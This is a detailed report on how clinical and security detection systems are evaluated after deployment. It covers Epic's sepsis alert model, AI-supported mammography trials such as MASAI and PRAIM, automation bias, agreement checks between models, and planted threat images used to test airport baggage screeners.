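Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Leakage also affected version 2 much less. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site.

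Dutta and colleagues ran a similar check on a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. Using the definition of sepsis on which the model had been trained, they found no loss of performance when they stopped counting at the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. They conclude that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. The four-system study found only a small drop for lactate, so the timing of lactate orders at Mass General Brigham may explain the larger drop there.

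The thresholds in the table show why one hospital cannot copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would have had far more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The median warning time before a patient met the sepsis criteria ranged from 1.9 hours at Emory to 10.3 hours in Oregon. The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops later, in patients who are already seriously ill, seems harder to predict. Oregon had a higher positive predictive value than MetroHealth despite its lower AUC, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

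The last column of the table concerns the first hour of care. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because such scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the hour and had no blood count. If these patients counted as misses, sensitivity would be 42% at Michigan (60% of the remaining 69.9%) and 54% at Emory.

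Clinicians had probably noticed many of these patients without help, because the study counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and antibiotics. The 60% figure fairly describes how well the model works when it has data, but a hospital that is thinking of ending its nurses' screening of new arrivals needs the lower figure.

### Scoring each patient or each prediction

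All the AUCs for whole stays come from reducing each patient's many scores to one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the result in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used 31,951 stays, 1,049 of them involving sepsis, at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. The hospitals ran version 2 without local tuning, and clinicians did not see the scores. The researchers set the threshold at 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

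The first test used one score per patient. This was the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who did not develop it, the highest from the whole stay. The test gave an AUC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 62% and six false alerts for every true one.

Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. They calculated the results separately for each hour after admission and averaged them. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

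The same scores can give very different results depending on how they are counted. If a patient's score stays above the threshold for 48 hours and the patient then develops sepsis, scoring the patient once gives one correct alert. Scoring every hour gives about eight correct alerts and 40 false alarms, because an alert counts as correct only if sepsis develops within about eight hours.

Scoring each patient once flatters the model in three ways, according to Tuttle and colleagues:

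- It picks a sepsis patient's score by looking back from the moment sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside can do.
- It throws away false alerts that a sepsis patient set off before the eight-hour window.
- Patients without sepsis usually go home sooner. Their median stay at Tufts was 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for sepsis patients, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

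The resulting sensitivity and specificity are each meaningful on their own. But the AUC combines a sensitivity measured over eight hours with a false-alarm rate measured over a whole stay, which doesn't match any decision a clinician makes.

One weakness of hourly scoring is that the results depend heavily on how far ahead the researchers look. In the example, an alert 20 hours before sepsis counts as false, though a doctor might have found it useful. In the four-system study, with a four-hour limit, staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis, depending on the site. With a 12-hour limit the range was 21 to 35, and for the whole stay it was four to eight. Hourly scoring also counts repeated high scores as separate alarms, although a nurse who has just examined a patient may not need to go back for each one.

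The Tufts AUC of 0.62 is well below what others have found by scoring predictions. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with the same eight-hour limit, and the four-system study got between 0.75 and 0.86 with a four-hour limit. Both tested locally tuned models, which probably explains some of the gap, and the averaging may explain more of it. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and scores were much more likely to cross the threshold soon after arrival. A method that pools all hours gives a model credit for scoring new arrivals higher than patients on their third day, while the Tufts method compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay.

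A hospital should choose the testing method that matches how its staff will respond to alerts. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, one score per patient is close to the right measure. If every alert brings a nurse to the bedside, the hospital needs to count alerts.

### Alert fatigue and muting

Hospital staff call the cry-wolf effect alert fatigue. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might balance this risk against the benefit of catching more cases. At Mass General Brigham, Version 2's positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached.

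The number of alerts is also a problem. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alarms, the model would have flagged 21.2% of the 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham study. That is about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals. About 29 of those patients had sepsis or would develop it.

Many hospitals therefore mute alerts for a few hours after one sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC of the hourly predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often have early false alerts, and that the mute after these alerts blocks more useful ones. For example, if an alert sounds at 6 a.m. and a nurse finds nothing wrong, but the patient gets worse at noon, the mute hides the new alert until 2 p.m.

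The figure of 0.53 probably understates what staff would know, because a nurse who saw the first alert might be watching that patient more closely. But it shows that the muting rule is part of the monitor, so a hospital should test the two together. In the four-system study, a simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones much more accurate. A hospital could let a sharp rise in the score override the mute, but it would need to test that rule too.

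### Which patients had sepsis

The most trusted way to decide whether a patient had sepsis is for a doctor to review the whole record. That is impractical for 200,000 encounters, so researchers use definitions that a computer can apply. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three such definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Cases found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
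| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model's scores were the same in all three rows, but the number of cases more than doubled from the strictest definition to the broadest. The model was trained using the Sepsis-3 definition, yet its AUC was highest under a different one. A hospital comparing two products therefore has to check that their makers used the same definition.

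The studies at Tufts and at the four health systems both used Sepsis-3, which counts only patients for whom clinicians ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the model doesn't alert and the doctors also miss a patient's sepsis, the study records the patient as not having sepsis and counts the lack of an alert as correct. The published sensitivities therefore measure the share of cases the model flagged among those that clinicians eventually recognised. To estimate how many cases both missed, a hospital would need doctors to review a sample of patients who had neither an alert nor treatment, perhaps starting with those who died or went unexpectedly to intensive care.

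### Whether the alerts help patients

A sepsis alert is useful only if patients do better with it. Researchers have studied patient outcomes much less often than accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured clinical outcomes in real use.

Some of the best evidence favours sepsis alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two trials that randomised patients individually or in groups. In an emergency department with 598 sepsis patients, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. In a Thai hospital,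 a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median time fell by only four minutes.

Other trials have had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* lists one randomised study in which machine-learning monitoring shortened stays and reduced deaths, and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

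The larger studies of mortality are mostly harder to interpret. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, monitored more than 590,000 patients at five hospitals. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But the comparison was not randomized. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients with obvious infections, who might have done better anyway, and more slowly to patients with several illnesses.

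*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system, with a plausible range of 9% to 29%. It found no clear difference in admissions to intensive care. The pooled figure is encouraging, but it averages over different alert systems, and its reliability depends on how sound the comparisons in the individual studies are.

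In one such comparison, a 2023 before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's own model. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who are looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases. Adding mild cases lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves. For example, if 20 of 100 recorded patients die, also recording 50 patients with milder sepsis who all survive would lower the death rate from 20% to 13%. Another study, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found that sepsis patients did not get antibiotics any sooner with Epic's model.

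A good alert with a well-organised response probably gets antibiotics to some patients sooner. It is less certain that such alerts save lives, and success with one system does not mean another will work. The trials compared ordinary care with ordinary care plus an alert, so they support using the alert as an aid. They did not test using the alert in place of other screening.

### Local validation and silent trials

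Local validation means testing a model on a hospital's own patients before using it there. The case for it extends beyond sepsis. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, and for all the models the average was lower than Epic's own figures. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to validate locally. The 2026 results support Epic's point about first-generation models, and the differences between the four health systems support its advice to validate locally.

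A silent trial, like the parallel running of NET-VISA, tests a model in live conditions without letting its mistakes affect anyone, because clinicians do not see the scores. Mass General Brigham trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, then ran it silently from March to August 2024 with its settings fixed. The later test period mattered because a model usually looks better on the records it learned from.

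The four health systems already depended on version 1 for patient care, so the researchers could not silence both models and compare them on equal terms. Instead, version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran in the background. This may have favored version 2. If one of its alerts led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the order could make the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition and so make the alert count as correct. Version 1 could not influence care this way because it ran in the background. The gap between the versions is probably too large and consistent to be explained by this alone, but a hospital can compare models fairly much more easily before it starts to rely on an alert.

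### Drift, and alerts that change their own record

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time, as patients, laboratory equipment or clinical habits change. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUC every week of their silent trial and found no drift. That is reassuring for five and a half months with an unchanged model, but it is little evidence about the next few years. A stable AUC could also hide a rise in false alarms. If a new laboratory machine added five points to every patient's score, the patients' ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but many more patients would cross the alert threshold.

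Measuring drift becomes harder once clinicians act on the alerts. Suppose that 150 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment and the model flags 100 of them, a sensitivity of 67%. Doctors treat those 100 early, and 30 recover without meeting the sepsis criteria. The records then show 120 sepsis cases, of which the model flagged 70, so its measured sensitivity falls to 58%. The 30 patients who benefited most from the alerts are counted as false alarms. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it may learn that the warning signs in those 30 patients are harmless.

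An alert can also cause the opposite error by prompting the orders that make a patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. They found that the rate of sepsis at each site stayed in line with earlier years, and they note that staff were already used to alerts from version 1. Both points make inflation less likely, but the rate could also have stayed steady because early treatment kept some patients out of the count while alerts brought others in.

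A hospital can avoid part of the problem by withholding alerts for a randomly chosen group of patients and comparing the two groups. This is easy to justify while nobody knows whether the alerts help, but harder once staff believe they do, and harder still if the hospital has cut back its other ways of detecting sepsis.

### What is still missing after deployment

Like hospitals, other organizations that deploy AI lack good methods for this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the gaps in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. The report, NIST AI 800-4, focuses on generative AI such as chatbots, but they consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

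Several of the gaps closely match the problems with sepsis alerts. Organisations lack trusted standards for monitoring and often have no agreed baseline for measuring decline. Records of the correct answer may arrive late, cost too much or not exist. Participants asked how to tell when a model is out of date, and how linking monitoring more closely to intervention affects the measurement of drift. Rao and colleagues leave open the last question, which also arises with the 30 successfully treated patients.

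Sepsis researchers are in some ways better placed than most to test a monitor, because they have hundreds of thousands of records, thousands of cases a year and imperfect definitions of sepsis that a computer can apply. Someone monitoring a chatbot for rare but serious harm may have none of these.

Follow-up studies are also uncommon. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 9.0% contained a study designed in advance to track the device after it went on the market. The paper calls for anyone who deploys AI in a high-stakes setting to name in advance who is responsible for it and what result would lead them to restrict or withdraw it. Participants in the NIST workshops were still asking who can act when monitoring turns up a problem. Before it switches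 on its sepsis alerts, a hospital could write down the sensitivity below which its nurses will go back to screening every patient, and name the person who makes that decision.

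## Breast-cancer screening: replacing one of two human readers

A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening tested replacing a human check with AI, whereas the sepsis trials tested alerts only as an addition to ordinary care. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images, or to a procedure in which AI selected most women's images for reading by only one radiologist.

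Women are screened every year or two, whereas most of the monitors discussed so far run continuously. Nobody has to respond to an image within minutes, and a radiologist can look at it again later. The trial therefore provides little evidence about speed of detection, but unusually strong evidence about removing a redundant human check.

### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer, and the early signs can be faint, so a radiologist who reads hundreds of normal images a week will miss some cancers. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram.

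In Germany the two readers work independently. If either sees something suspicious, both meet with a senior radiologist to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The first step uses the "either" rule, which catches more cancers, and the meeting then removes most of the extra false alarms.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, found that the first reader alone detected 63.7% of cancers and double reading detected 73.9%, each with a specificity of about 98%. Without the second reader, the programme would have missed about 10 more of every 100 cancers.

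Even so, two readers miss many more cancers than two independent detectors would. If the second reader had been as good as the first and had erred independently, the pair would have missed 0.363 × 0.363, or 13%, of the cancers, but they missed 26%. Some cancers do not show on the image, so no number of readers could find them, and the readers sometimes dismiss a cancer that one of them had flagged.

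The second reading also takes up a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings.

### How the trial used the AI score

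The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), recruited women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, and only 0.2% declined to take part. A computer assigned each woman to a group after staff had taken her images, so neither she nor the staff knew her group during imaging. The radiologists knew which group's images they were reading. They rolled a die before each session to choose the group, so the same 16 radiologists read for both.

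In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

- One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.
- The program put an extra flag on roughly the riskiest 1%. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

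The program failed to analyse 342 examinations, which went through the standard procedure instead. This fallback is sensible but depends on having enough radiologists available.

This arrangement concentrated the second readings on the examinations most likely to show cancer. Lång and colleagues reported interim results for the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, radiologists found 208 of the 244 cancers among the 2,875 examinations that scored 10, or one cancer per 14 examinations. They found six cancers among the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7.

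Those counts leave out the cancers that everyone missed. In earlier studies of the same program version, only 45% of the cancers found between screenings had scored 10. Under the trial's rules, only one reader would have checked the other 55%.

The interim analysis was also a safety check. The researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. It found 6.1 per 1,000 with 44% fewer readings, so they continued. They did not measure the time saved, but estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

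### Cancers that appear between screenings

The number of cancers found at screening does not show how many the radiologists missed. Doctors cannot perform biopsies on 100,000 apparently healthy women, so researchers wait for missed cancers to appear as interval cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

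The whole-trial figures for interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The other whole-trial figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
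| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found more cancers with no significant increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

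About two thirds of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The AI group's sensitivity was therefore 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. With 93 interval cancers, it would still have been 78%.

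Doctors found about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should give both groups about the same number. Chance may explain part of the gap. AI probably found some of the extra cancers earlier, before the next screening would have caught them. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that both groups had the same number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. This favours earlier detection as the explanation, but results from the next round of screening would be a better test.

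Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of missed cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier three-dimensional mammograms of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 17% of the cancers were clear misses, 41% had shown no sign at the time, and the rest had shown only minimal signs. A slow-growing cancer that a radiologist overlooks may also cause no symptoms before the next screening, in which case it isn't counted as an interval cancer.

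### Non-inferiority and the 20% margin

A trial that finds no significant difference between two methods may have been too small to detect one. When researchers want to replace an established method with a cheaper one, they often use a non-inferiority test instead. They decide in advance how much worse the new method can acceptably be, and they accept it only if the whole range of differences plausibly consistent with the data stays within that limit.

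The MASAI researchers set the limit at 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening stayed within the limit. The interval also extends above 1, so the result doesn't show that AI-supported screening reduced interval cancers.

A 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, in exchange for about 92,000 fewer readings by radiologists. Lång and colleagues say they weighed workload against interval cancers in setting the margin, but judging whether that exchange is fair takes more than statistics. A country with plenty of radiologists could reasonably insist on a stricter margin. The best estimate is that AI reduced interval cancers, but the trial could not rule out an increase of up to 18%.

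Even this fairly loose margin needed 100,000 women and two years of follow-up.

### AI beside two readers in Germany

The largest real-world study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covers 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists who used a program called Vara detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate did not rise.

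The PRAIM study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some used it for images it had already tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable examinations, and several further checks gave similar results. But two radiologists still read every image, so PRAIM tested AI as an aid. Its results make it more plausible that AI can improve screening in many clinics, but don't show that a clinic can replace one of the two readers with AI.

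### What the radiologist sees first

A screening programme that uses one radiologist and one AI program still has two detectors. How independent they are depends largely on what the radiologist knows before looking at the image.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, which used a different design. The radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result, and an image with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

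| Study | What radiologists see before reading | What they see later |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | The risk score | Marks on suspicious areas, for scores of 8 to 10 |
| PRAIM | A "normal" tag on the examinations that look safest to the AI | An alert, if they find nothing in an image the AI rates as highly suspicious |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Nothing from the AI | The AI's findings, at the consensus meeting |

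The MASAI researchers deliberately showed radiologists the score first, expecting them to look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. This may well improve the average result, but it weakens the human check on the AI's misses. If the AI gives a cancer a score of 2, the only person who could catch the mistake already expects a normal image.

PRAIM's alert avoids this problem because it appears after the radiologist has formed an opinion, but its "normal" tag does not avoid it. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Some of that difference is intended, since easy images should take less time.

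The study's counts also suggest that the tag may have made radiologists less attentive. Where at least one radiologist used the AI software, the readers found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI classified as normal. Where neither did, they found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. This is only weak evidence, because the numbers are small and radiologists chose which software to use.

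ScreenTrustCAD's design keeps the human and the AI most independent. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists in that study. MASAI's ratio was 1.29, but the studies used different software and procedures, so the difference does not show that revealing the score works better. No trial on this scale has yet randomly varied only the order of disclosure.

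### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, aided by suggested grades from what the radiologists were told was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggested grades wrong.

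| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not measure how well the radiologists would have done without any suggestion, and results from a test session may not apply in a clinic. Still, a second reader who follows wrong suggestions this often adds much less protection than one would expect from that reader's unaided accuracy.

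In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whose images had the extra-high-risk flag, so they clearly did not follow every alarm. Lång and colleagues inferred from the steady false-positive rate that the AI had not introduced a harmful bias. That rate only shows whether radiologists followed the AI's false alarms. If they trusted a wrongly low score, they would miss a cancer, which could appear only in the later interval-cancer figures. Those figures are reassuring for the procedure as a whole, but they can't show how often a low score misled a radiologist.

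Radiologists can also reject correct AI advice. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers settled 8,732 cases that needed arbitration, drawn from past images of 50,000 women at two British centres. They correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also overruled it on some cancers that doctors later diagnosed between screenings or at the next one. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts they rejected.

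A programme could learn more by recording each radiologist's opinion before showing them the AI's output, then recording any change. It would then know how often the AI's output led radiologists to correct an error and how often it led them to make one.

### Whether radiologists keep their skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for bowel growths that may become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, rates the evidence that AI helps as strongest in colonoscopy and breast screening. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when the AI was off.

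One study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. It covered only the first few months after the centres introduced AI and did not follow doctors who had stopped using it, so it cannot show whether the decline reverses.

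MASAI was not designed to detect skill loss either. Because sessions were randomised, its radiologists read about half of them without AI, which probably helped them stay in practice. The detection rate with two radiologists was 5.1 per 1,000 at the interim analysis and 5.0 over the whole trial, which shows no sign of a sharp decline. A programme that uses AI for every image gives its radiologists no such practice, but it could schedule regular sessions without AI and track the results. This would reveal a decline and perhaps slow it.

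A programme that has to return to two human readers for every woman needs enough readers as well as skilled ones. At MASAI's workload, the change would mean 79% more readings, which a programme that had cut posts could not take on immediately.

### Checking a model before the answer is known

A screening programme may wait two years to learn about a missed cancer. It could detect some problems sooner by running other AI models on the same images and checking whether the results agree. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested this method on a commercial AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. They trained five other models for the same task and compared the results of all six on 2,919 scans. The method doesn't require access to the commercial tool's internal workings.

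| | Commercial program right | Commercial program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The program was wrong on 9% of the scans where all five models agreed with it and on 35% of the others. A radiologist could use the level of agreement to decide which scans need a closer look, and a hospital could watch for a sudden change in it as an early sign of drift. Such a change would not show which of the models had become worse.

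The check is weakest on the 138 scans that all six models got wrong. The study's totals imply that 117 of these were missed bleeds, out of 532 bleeds that the commercial program missed. In those 117 cases, the check would have given the radiologist false confidence. Most of the 138 scans showed very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding, such as a calcium deposit. The five checking models were also all trained on the same public collection of scans, and Fang and colleagues could not find out whether the commercial program was too. A later section examines such shared errors.

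A hospital must also decide how much disagreement should trigger a warning. When the commercial program reported no bleeding, Fang and colleagues issued a warning only if all five models disagreed with it, so the check would have flagged only some of the other 415 missed bleeds. Even with this strict rule, the results depended on how common bleeding was. If 30% of patients had bleeding, acting on the warnings would raise accuracy by 3.4% and cause unnecessary reviews in 1.1% of cases. If 5% had bleeding, the gain would fall to 0.4% and unnecessary reviews would rise to 1.4%. Among women at screening, the rate of breast cancer is much lower than 5%.

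A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that the check worked less well for some gender, age and racial groups. The check also needs labelled examples for each new task. A hospital would still need radiologists to read a random sample of the scans on which all the models agree, since that is the only way to find the errors the models share.

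### Other products, other women and no radiologist at all

MASAI tested one version of one AI product, with one make of mammography machine and one group of mostly experienced radiologists. The trial took place in Sweden, where radiologists recall about 2% of women, roughly half the German rate. It did not record race or ethnicity. It found 31 lobular cancers with AI and 40 without. The difference may be due to chance, but lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and screening with AI could have good overall sensitivity and still be worse at detecting one type of cancer.

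Even an update to the same product can change its results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, when Google tried its mammography AI on live data at 12 British sites, the images differed enough from earlier test data that the threshold needed resetting, which is another reason to validate locally.

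MASAI provides no direct evidence about fully autonomous reading, because at least one radiologist read every image. Other studies provide only indirect evidence. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone picked out 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, but two radiologists still read each image and could catch what the AI missed. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the images tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. This assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images exactly as they did in the study, even though a much higher share would show cancer. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* found that replacing both readers would probably be the most cost-effective choice for the UK, but this result came from a model of 100,000 women, not a trial.

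The UK is now testing the smaller step, replacing one of two readers, on a much larger scale. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced a three-year study of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites to find out whether most images need only one specialist. A specialist will still see every scan, so this trial won't test autonomous reading either.

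## Weapons detection and planted tests

Breast-screening programmes find about five cancers in every 1,000 women, so a large trial can estimate how many they miss. Airport security officers almost never see a real bomb, so airports plant artificial threats and count how many the officers catch. The same method could measure how well AI weapons detectors work in schools and on public transport, where much of the public evidence comes from sales claims, lawsuits and single incidents.

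### Artificial threats in real luggage

Airport screeners look at an X-ray image of each bag and decide within seconds whether it needs further search. Many airports test them with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who flags the bag learns at once that the threat was artificial. The software records each screener's hit rate, which is sensitivity measured on planted events.

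*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

The reliability of the 88% figure depends on how realistic the planted images are. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle, and others showed a scene that no attacker would choose. The problem affected 65% of images in which the software had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag.

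Unrealistic images are probably easier to catch. If screeners caught all of the unrealistic 34%, an average detection rate of 88% would mean they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the method still serves its purpose, since two thirds of the images looked real. That is fair for finding the weakest screeners at an airport, because all the screeners there see the same flawed images, but less fair for estimating how many real weapons get through.

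Threat image projection also tests only the person at the screen. The software adds the threat after the X-ray machine has produced the image, and the test ends before the next step. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes that step as typically a check for traces of explosive and a search by hand.

### Covert testers

Covert testing covers the whole checkpoint, with undercover officers posing as passengers and trying to carry mock weapons through. In a 2015 test by the US Department of Homeland Security, checkpoints failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. IFSEC Global reported that two years later testers still got through more than 70% of the time. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, replied that it took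 the findings very seriously and was acting on them.

These results and the 88% hit rate come from different countries and measure different things, so they may not conflict. A covert tester can get through because of a fault in the machine, a lapse by the screener or a careless search. Testers also know the procedures and may aim for weak points, so their success rate is probably higher than an ordinary smuggler's and may be closer to a well-prepared attacker's.

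Covert tests are slow and expensive, while software can plant threat images all day. The European airport used each stored image an average of about 375 times a year. An airport needs both methods because many planted images can track a screener's performance over time, and a few covert tests can expose failures elsewhere at the checkpoint.

### People miss more when targets are rare

Planted threats have a second use. In laboratory experiments, people miss a much larger share of targets when targets seldom appear.

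| Task | Share of images with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tools among overlapping objects | 50% | 7% |
| Finding tools among overlapping objects | 10% | 16% |
| Finding tools among overlapping objects | 1% | 30% |
| Finding threats in luggage X-rays | 50% | 20% |
| Finding threats in luggage X-rays | 2% | 46% |

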